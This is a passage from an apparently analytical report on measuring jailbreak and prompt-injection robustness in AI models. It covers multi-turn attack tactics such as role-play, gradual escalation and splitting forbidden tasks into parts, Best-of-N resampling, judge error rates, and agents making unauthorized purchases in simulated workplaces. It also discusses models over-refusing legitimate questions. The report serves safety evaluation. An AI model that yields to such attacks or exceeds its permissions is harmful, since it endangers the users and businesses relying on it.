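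OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces show that instructions can also change the comparison between two models. Without instructions about when to ask the user's permission, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. With the instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times. Businesses that build products on these models write their own system prompts, and a lab can test only a few of the possible prompts.

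Finally, a lab can test with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the protections it uses in production, and says the tests measure "one layer of robustness". For Gray Swan's hidden-instruction tests, it reports results from a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Leaving safeguards off probably makes the finished product look worse than it is. Leaving out languages or patient attackers probably has the opposite effect, but readers can't assume that these errors cancel out.

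### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The largest direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn results is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which reports tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so stands to gain if buyers conclude that models need extra protection. Cisco has also collaborated with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models it tested.

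Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn part had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model. Attackers could adapt to the model's replies. They used role-play, ambiguous context and gradual escalation, reframed refused requests, and split forbidden tasks into parts. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models, rounded to whole percentages. The single-turn figures for the Nova models are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang report.

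| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

On single prompts, Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning look equally risky. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. GPT-5.4 had one of the lower rates on single prompts, but in conversations it did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which failed about 12% and 13% of the time.

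The reasoning setting lets Grok work through a problem before it answers. Turning it on cut the multi-turn rate by about 45 percentage points, more than the difference between most pairs of models in the study. A buyer who reads one figure for "Grok 4.1 Fast" needs to know which setting the tester used.

The Nova results suggest that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who has several turns can open with the best single prompt and stop if it works, so extra turns alone shouldn't make a model harder to attack. The tests also seem to cover different subjects. Hate speech, profanity and specialized advice had the highest single-turn rates, while the multi-turn categories include murder and forest exploitation. Conley and Chang also count attacks rather than conversations in the multi-turn rate. If four attacks in a conversation fail and the fifth succeeds, that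 apparently adds one success in five, even though the attacker got what they wanted. The study is good evidence that the two tests rank models differently, but it can't show how much of the change comes from the extra turns.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The published margins of error are calculated as if each attack were independent, but attacks in the same conversation may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, GPT-5.4's margin would grow from about 4 points to about 9. Its multi-turn rate would still be far above its single-turn rate, but the ranking of the eight models between 8% and 16% would be very uncertain.

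Conley and Chang chose some prompts because they had high success rates, which could introduce the selection effect described earlier. They also relied on existing labels without rechecking them, so any errors by the judges remain in the results. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of finished products. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such protections "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much they help, which could vary considerably by developer.

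### Why labs test so little of the range

A test set built from a usage policy misses whatever the policy leaves out, and it may not even test what the policy covers. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to check 160 prompts that academic researchers had written from the usage policies of large AI companies, because the prompts were public. They judged that answering 1 of the 10 prompts about political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering 7 would be borderline and answering 2 would be harmless. They found a similar problem among the prompts about adult content, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

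The law gives companies another reason to focus on a short list of threats. Large developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a California law, SB 53, requires these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The European Union's Code of Practice also requires frameworks from companies that sign it. A company therefore has a legal reason to run the tests it has promised, and perhaps to promise few. It may also worry that its test results could be used to sue it, but that motive is hard to document from outside.

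The frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic harms. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that they tend to focus on categories fixed in advance, such as hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with that proposal. The scores also measure only written commitments, and a lab may test for more harms than its framework mentions. But a lab that is short of time will probably drop those additional tests before the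 ones in its framework.

Experts are expensive. Anthropic uses human experts and participants to test its most advanced models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, but it used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5 because it isn't one of those models. Native speakers who can judge a reply in Hausa may be harder to find than chemists. The work can also be unpleasant, and Onuoha and colleagues say that some projects have only one person check each item so that fewer people have to read abusive material. This is a decent reason, but it means nobody can catch that person's mistakes.

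Product priorities probably matter too. A company that sells a coding agent has reason to test harmful coding requests before it tests requests in Swahili. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Conley and Chang found smaller gaps between single-turn and multi-turn results at developers whose public statements emphasized safety, and the biggest gaps at those that emphasized their models' increasing power. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five developers and a company's public statements are a poor guide to how its staff spend their time.

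### When a narrow test is enough

No lab could test everything. Suppose a lab wanted to cover 10 harms, 3 levels of attacker skill, 20 languages, single messages and conversations, 3 sets of tools, 2 system prompts, and safeguards on and off. That makes 14,400 combinations, or 1.44 million tests with 100 attack goals for each. Most of those tests would be irrelevant to any particular decision. A shop that wants an English-speaking chatbot that can't browse the web has no use for tests of hostile web pages. It would learn more from 500 well-chosen conversations about refunds and abusive customers.

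Testing without safeguards can be right for the same reason. A developer that wants to know whether its new training method made the model itself more resistant would learn little from a test in which filters block most attacks before they reach the model. OpenAI says it runs its tests of challenging conversations without safeguards to check that the model's underlying behavior is good enough.

Anthropic's decision about Haiku 5.5 is a harder case. Anthropic had to decide whether the model reached the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons. It had already concluded that Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which are much more capable in this area, fell below that threshold. If they fall below it, a weaker model should too, and a few automated tests are enough to confirm that Haiku 5.5 is weaker. A full expert study would have cost a lot and probably wouldn't have changed the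 decision.

The argument requires Haiku 5.5 to be weaker than Mythos 5.1 at everything that matters for such weapons, and Anthropic found an exception. Haiku 5.5 did better on one part of one test, which asked for predictions about RNA sequences. Anthropic kept its conclusion because the model struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long, open-ended research tasks. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion covers only one threshold for one small model, not how often Haiku 5.5 would help with fraud.

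## Why labels differ between and within labs

Two labs could run the same fraud test and still disagree about which replies help with fraud. Their policies may differ, or people applying the same policy may read a reply differently. The judge, which is usually a program, may also misapply a rule that everyone understands. A lab can reduce the judge's mistakes by checking its labels against human labels, and reduce disagreement among people by writing clearer rules. But two labs with different policies will keep producing different labels however carefully they work.

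### One leaflet under two policies

Suppose a user asks a model for a leaflet urging people to vote for a council candidate because she extended the town's bus routes. She did extend them, and the model writes an honest leaflet addressed to the whole town.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning, so a grader who applied it literally would count the leaflet as a failure. Anthropic also had a broad ban on campaign material until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, that disrupt democratic processes or that target particular voters. A grader who applied the narrower policy would accept the leaflet.

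Both graders applied their own lab's standard correctly, but the standards differ, and people can reasonably prefer either one. Suppose each lab puts 50 requests like this into a test of 1,000, and both models write every leaflet and handle everything else perfectly. The first lab will report a failure rate of 5% and the second will report 0%. More labelled data wouldn't remove the difference, because each figure is correct under its lab's standard.

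The leaflet could get two labels even within OpenAI. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec let models write general political persuasion but forbid manipulation aimed at particular people or groups, so a grader working from the Model Spec would pass the leaflet. The Model Spec and OpenAI's rules for customers don't really conflict, since the Model Spec covers how the model should respond and the rules cover what customers may do with the product. But a lab that reports a rate of "policy violations" needs to specify which document its graders used, and which version, because at Anthropic the same leaflet would have failed in August 2025 and passed in October.

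### Categories that don't line up

Differences like this are hard to spot in a system card, because labs report results under short category names. Several groups have tried to put the categories into a common scheme. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) probably has the most detailed taxonomy, with 314 types of risk taken from 8 government frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of 9 AI companies. The researchers grouped these into 45 broader categories, then 16, then 4. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses this taxonomy to test models.

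Other schemes are much shorter. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, used 12 hazard categories in the first full version of its AILuminate safety test. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, has 14, most of them from an earlier MLCommons list. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five public tests that cover six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

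All of these schemes have some place for violence. The leaflet is harder to place.

| Scheme | Number of categories | Where the leaflet belongs |
|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 314 | Political persuasion |
| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 | Nowhere |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Nowhere, although there is a category called "Elections" |
| HELM Safety | 6 | Nowhere |

Llama Guard's "Elections" category covers false information about how elections work, such as the wrong date for voting. OpenAI bans campaigning, so an accurate campaign leaflet would break OpenAI's rule but not Llama Guard's. Someone who matched categories by name might still pair the two.

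A judge can also have its own built-in policy. If OpenAI used Llama Guard 3 to enforce its ban on campaigning, the program would pass every honest campaign leaflet. Under OpenAI's rule these would be missed failures, even though the program had applied Meta's rule correctly. AIR 2024, by contrast, takes its categories from many governments and companies, so a model can fail on a category that its own developer never meant to forbid.

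### When people disagree

People given the same policy and the same transcript can still reach different verdicts. Researchers often measure their agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is useful for safety tests because most responses are acceptable, which makes raw agreement high even by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of responses would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their kappa is only 0.44.

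Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of other people's attacks. On the original scale from 0 to 4, the kappa among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. Some of the disagreement was therefore about degree, and some came from attackers rating their own attacks differently from the reviewers. But the reviewers still disagreed a good deal about a yes-or-no question, which isn't surprising, since the project had not defined "harmful".

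Clearer instructions probably help labellers agree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and reached a kappa of 0.692. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and labellers had to pass a 10-example quiz before starting. The researchers checked 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. However, the scale measures whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code that doesn't run can still count as harmful. Labellers can agree more easily on whether a model complied than on whether its answer would help a criminal, and a quiz also screens out people who read the rule differently.

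Some disagreement reflects the raters' values or experience, and testing the raters cannot settle who is right. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to preserve this kind of disagreement. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The records include the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, so users of the data can see how raters split on each conversation and whether the split was related to any of these traits.

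A lab that collects several verdicts on the same response has to decide how to combine them. For example, a lab might have three raters independently judge each of 100 borderline responses, where 40% of qualified raters would call any given response a failure. If the lab requires all three raters to agree, it will count about 6 failures. If it uses a majority vote, it will count about 35, and if it counts any response that at least one rater flagged, about 78. A cautious lab could sensibly count a single flag as a failure for child safety and require all three for rude jokes, but a reader who sees only the failure rate can't tell which rule the lab used.

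### How judge errors change the rate

Once a lab has settled on a rule, it can ask how often its judge breaks it. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate. The judge catches some share of the real failures, called the *true positive rate* or TPR. It also wrongly counts some share of the acceptable responses as failures, called the *false positive rate* or FPR. Real failures make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all responses, so the ones the judge catches make up $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$. Acceptable responses make up the other $1 - \alpha$, of which the judge wrongly counts $\text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$. The total is what the lab will report, on average:

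$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge's errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Both models in their example fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
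| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures the judge catches (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Acceptable responses it wrongly counts (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B. A lab that checked only overall accuracy would find the judge equally accurate on both models and would report that A was safer.

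Most labs report failure rates far below 50%, where false alarms matter more. Suppose a model truly fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses as failures. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are real failures, and the judge catches 90. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 acceptable responses. The lab therefore reports 288 failures, or 2.9%, and about 69% of them are false.

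If the next model is ten times safer and truly fails 0.1% of the time, its measured rate with the same judge will be 2.1%. The measured rate should not fall below about 2% however safe the model becomes, because the judge's false positive rate is about 2%. Two models that both fail 1% of the time will also have measured rates of 1.9% and 3.9% if the judge's false positive rate is 1% on the first and 3% on the second.

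The more tries an attacker gets, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a judge has a 2% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies to the same request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns about this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that randomly alters a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply most likely to count as harmful. Such an attack may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of the model's.

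### What judges get wrong

Good evidence shows that judges make enough mistakes to matter, though how often they do varies a lot between studies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst result. The researchers attacked four open models, used one judge to pick out harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of those. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. On a balanced selection from this set, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

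Judges may do better on an ordinary test. One judge had already flagged every response in this set as harmful, so most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label, were gone. But a published success rate counts the responses that a judge has flagged, so poor performance on such responses is a serious problem for that rate.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their judge against 600 human labels. It wrongly counted 2.3% of acceptable responses as failures and missed 23.6% of real failures, and both rates varied with the model and the subject. These misses could affect their main results, because they call an attack "universal" only if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in some area. If the average error rates applied everywhere, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. If the judge missed more than a quarter of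 a particular model's failures, even an attack that always worked on that model would be expected to score below 75%.

Researchers calculate error rates in different ways, so published rates need to be checked before they are used. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge. It divides the judge's 10 false alarms and 26 misses by all 270 responses that the experts labelled. The formula requires false alarms as a share of acceptable responses and misses as a share of real failures. The study's other figures imply about 76 acceptable responses and 194 failures, so both error rates are about 13%.

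The study concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, since the judge missed more failures than it falsely reported. This makes sense for a sample in which 72% of responses were failures. With the same error rates, though, the judge would report a failure rate of about 17% for a model that truly fails 5% of the time, and it would overstate any failure rate below about 50%.

Similar totals can hide labeling mistakes. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labeled 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe. The study describes the two as closely consistent. But the totals would be the same whether GPT-4o raised 14 false alarms and missed nothing or raised 50 and missed 36. Only a comparison of the individual labels can show which happened.

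The same study had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade an open model's responses in ten languages. In English, GPT-4o called 9 responses unsafe and Haiku called 8 unsafe. Their Swahili counts were also close, at 129 and 133, but GPT-4o set aside 94 responses as invalid and Haiku set aside 71. By GPT-4o's labels, the open model's unsafe rate in Swahili is 41% if a lab counts invalid responses in the total and 59% if it leaves them out.

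A judge's errors also depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Judges also disagreed with each other on the same input. A lab that adds financial advice to its test may therefore change its judge's accuracy as well as the mix of attacks.

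The tested model's style can affect labels even within one kind of harm. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13.7%. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could do instead. A model that refused without adding anything would probably have avoided these false positives, so this judge would make the more helpful model look less safe.

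Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a rule-based judge and one based on GPT-4 often misjudged Claude 2.1's way of responding safely. The researchers who noticed it said this rarely happened with other models. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that judges can also favor models from the same company and can pass a harmful response because it includes a warning. A lab that uses its own model to grade both its own and a rival's models therefore has a particular reason to check the results by hand. Grading errors were also a problem when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025.

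Which judge is better can depend on how often the model fails. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with the human labels overall. The GPT judge may still be the better choice for a model that rarely fails. Suppose one judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of harmless answers, while another catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. On a set that is half failures, the first judge is right 90% of the time and the second 84%. On a model that fails 1% of the time, the measured failure rate would be 15.8% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second.

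### Correcting the rate

If a lab knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to an estimate of the true one:

$$\text{estimated true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example, $(0.0288 - 0.02) / (0.90 - 0.02) = 0.01$, which recovers the true rate of 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires the judge to flag real failures more often than acceptable responses. If the two rates are close, the denominator is small, and any error in them produces a much larger error in the estimate.

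The lab needs human labels for some responses that the judge flagged and some that it passed. These responses should come from the same model, kinds of attack and subjects as the test. The judge's published accuracy on someone else's data isn't enough, because its error rates vary with all three. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method.

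The lab also needs many labels. Suppose people label 500 acceptable responses from the model that truly fails 1% of the time, and the judge has wrongly flagged 10 of them. That suggests a false positive rate of 2%, but anything from about 1.1% to 3.6% is plausible. The corrected failure rate would be 2.0% at the low end of that range and below zero at the high end. To estimate the false positive rate to within 0.3 percentage points, the lab would need about 8,400 labelled acceptable responses. If it chose responses at random, it would also have to read about 1,000 to find 10 real failures, which are too few to measure how many the judge misses.

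When failures are rare, it may take less work to have people read everything the judge flagged. In the example, they would read 288 of 10,000 responses, throw out the 198 false alarms and keep 90 failures, giving a rate of 0.9%, which is much closer to the true rate than 2.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a version of this correction that multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agree are harmful. This removes false alarms but recovers only $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$, so it still leaves out the failures the judge missed.

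Some labs check one program against another because human labels are expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. This is useful for the system's purpose of finding misuse among real users, but the 78% is based on the classifier's flags, some of which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A correction based on the classifier's labels would count such discoveries as false alarms.

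### Counting refusals and grading harm

For years the usual success criterion was whether the model refused a harmful request. A judge can easily recognize most refusals, and people mostly agree about them, but refusal isn't the same as safety.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI changed its training with GPT-5 because teaching a model to either comply fully or refuse works badly for *dual-use* requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses. A question about how a virus spreads might come from a nurse or a terrorist, and the model can't tell which. OpenAI instead began to judge the model's answer, penalizing answers that broke safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewarding safe answers for being helpful. The model could answer in general terms, leave out dangerous details, or refuse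 and suggest something else. In OpenAI's tests, this approach made models more helpful and safer on dual-use requests, and the remaining failures were less severe.

An attack success rate can't show whether a model's failures have become less severe, because it counts a slightly too detailed chemistry explanation and a complete weapon recipe as one failure each.

A test that counts refusals as successes can rank the more dangerous of two models as safer. Suppose each model gets 100 dual-use questions about hacking. The first refuses 60, answers 30 safely and gives dangerous details in 10. The second refuses 5, answers 90 safely and gives dangerous details in 5. The first scores higher on this test, although it gives dangerous details twice as often and turns away many more people with legitimate questions.

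Anthropic made a similar argument in a post on November 13, 2026. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety test as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely and how severe the harm would be. The definition covers people who intend harm and people who don't, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug. A wrong answer could be dangerous even though nobody attacked the model and it had no reason to refuse.

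Anthropic's clearest example is a model that refuses every question about suicide, which could get a perfect refusal score while failing people who need help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. It recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals separately, and checking AI graders against human experts.

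Counting refusals still works well for some harms. Two and a half weeks after Anthropic's post, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, and covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Refusing is usually the right response to requests involving these harms, so the index should mostly agree with a harm-based test. The two are likely to disagree about the dual-use requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had in mind.

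Harm is harder to grade consistently than refusal. A grader may need to know whether a procedure would work, whether the details are already easy to find, and how much they would help someone with a particular level of skill. Few people can answer these questions about explosives, and those who can may not agree. A lab that switches from counting refusals to grading harm gets closer to what it wants to measure, but it should expect less agreement among its graders and more errors from its judge.

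A failure rate that counts only useful help also depends on the model's abilities. If a weak model complies with a request for a bomb recipe but writes a useless one, it fails on the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. It may pass under the rule OpenAI uses in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, which counts only responses that could meaningfully help someone do harm. If the lab then trains a more capable model that complies just as often but writes recipes that work, the failure rate will rise under OpenAI's rule and stay the same on the *Coin Flip* scale.

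## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose one lab reports an attack success rate of 3% and another reports 5%, and each has applied its own success criterion carefully. Each rate estimates the probability of success under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate measures its own probability well.

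Their analogy is a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. The comparison breaks the first condition because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities. Enrolling more patients would only make the estimate of each more precise. The comparison would break the second condition if the researchers followed both groups for the same period but counted patients they had lost touch with as alive.

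Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the lab may have trained its model on the test set between runs. Different procedures can also produce comparable results. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, a lab would need different prompts in English and French, but it could compare the results if it used one definition of toxic speech and adapted the test properly for each language.

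The first condition also rules out some comparisons within a single model. If a model fails 20% of prompts about adult content and 5% of prompts about hate speech, it may be weaker on adult content, or the lab may have written harder prompts on that subject. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving one class a beginner's test and another a graduate exam. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of prompts were random samples of what users ask.

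### How extra tries raise the rate

The number of tries plays much the same role as the follow-up period in the trial. If each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1 - p$. If the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so:

$$\text{chance of at least one success in } k \text{ tries} = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
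|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a real case. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their new attack with an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for the established one. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the two rates measured different things. Huang's team had generated one output per goal for the established attack but 392 for their own (8 under each of 49 settings). They then used a program to pick the most promising of the 392 and asked the judge about that one.

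Even a weak attack can reach 89% this way. If each output had a 0.56% chance of success and the program always found a success when there was one, the best of 392 would succeed 89% of the time. The new attack may still have been better, but the two percentages are not evidence that it was. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also score the established attack on the best of 392 outputs, using versions of its prompt that the researchers had already generated.

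They then reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. A single output succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the best of 49 outputs succeeded much more often under settings that made outputs more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals and raised it slightly on others where it had been near zero.

For example, suppose an attacker has two goals, one that succeeds on 40% of tries and another that never does. The average is 20% per try, and after 49 tries the attacker has almost certainly achieved only the first goal, so the success rate is 50%. If the chances are instead 37% and 3%, the average is still 20% per try, but the attacker has a 78% chance of achieving the harder goal within 49 tries, and the expected success rate rises to 89%.

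Repetition alone may account for much of the apparent success of more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each given about 50 tries per goal, with plain requests, which got one try. On Llama 2 7B, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best attack method scored 88% and many of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, with no attack, 83% succeeded at least once.

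The 83% is a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 would help someone do harm, because this set includes harmless requests and 50 tries produce extra false alarms. The judge also differed from the one in the original study, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Both Llama 2 models date from 2023 and provide little evidence about current systems, but a lab could make the same counting error with any model.

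### Attempts, goals and templates

Even with a fixed number of tries, researchers can summarize the results in several ways. Suppose an attacker has three templates and 100 goals. The first template works on 40 goals, the second on 30 others, and the third on the remaining 30. A paper could report an attack success rate of 33% (the average across templates), 40% (the best template), or 100% (the share of goals on which at least one template works). Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the name "Top-1" for more than one such calculation and often leave the calculation out of the code they release.

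*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and roughly 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. But attackers produced every target behavior in every model, so the success rate by behavior was 100%.

The choice of metric can even affect whether a safeguard seems to help. Anthropic ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios and reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. With an added safeguard that inspects material before the model acts on it, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be due to chance, but a lab that published only one of the figures could make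 the safeguard look helpful or harmful, depending on which it chose.

Labs sometimes have good reasons for using an unusual denominator. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and encounter different numbers of attacks. An agent that rarely reaches the hostile page because it navigates poorly therefore doesn't appear more resistant. This works for measuring resistance to attacks, though a customer might also want to know how often the agent encounters one.

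### The Claude Opus 4.5 figures

In November 2025, Anthropic published a chart of how often prompt-injection attacks succeeded against five models at three limits on the number of attempts. Willison (2025) wrote out the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. All five models had their thinking modes on.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
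| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures that VentureBeat reported as results from coding environments come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. Anthropic's system card uses budgets of 1, 10 and 100 tries for ART, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the figures to a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. The separate coding test uses budgets of 1 and 200 tries. In that test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on one try and 10.0% within 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Taking 4.7% as the single-try coding rate would overstate it by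 a factor of roughly 7 to 16.

If every goal in the ART test had a 4.7% chance of success per try, and the tries were independent, the formula would give success rates of about 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100. The actual figures are 33.6% and 63.0%, so at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong.

The goals may differ in difficulty. If attacks never worked on 37% of the goals and had a 7.5% chance of success per try on the rest, the expected rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the published ones. Other mixtures could produce similar figures, so the goals may not divide this neatly.

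The tries may also be related. On ART, each try at a target behavior uses a different attack from a selected list, and attacks that share an idea will probably fail together. The published benchmark has 4,700 attacks for 44 behaviors, about 107 each, so 100 tries would use up most of an average list. If none of the listed attacks produces a behavior, the model counts as resisting it, even though a new attack might work.

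Either explanation would keep the 100-try rate below the formula's prediction. An attacker who learns from each failure could push the rate above it.

Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 has more direct evidence that goals differ. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With thinking on, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in a single scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.54% chance of success, about 9 of the 14 scenarios would be expected to have at least one.

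With results for each goal, researchers can make good predictions about larger budgets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per try varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters. They try every goal $n$ times, count the successes on each, and use the counts to estimate the parameters. If $R_n$ is the success rate after $n$ tries, the rate after a larger number $N$ is approximately:

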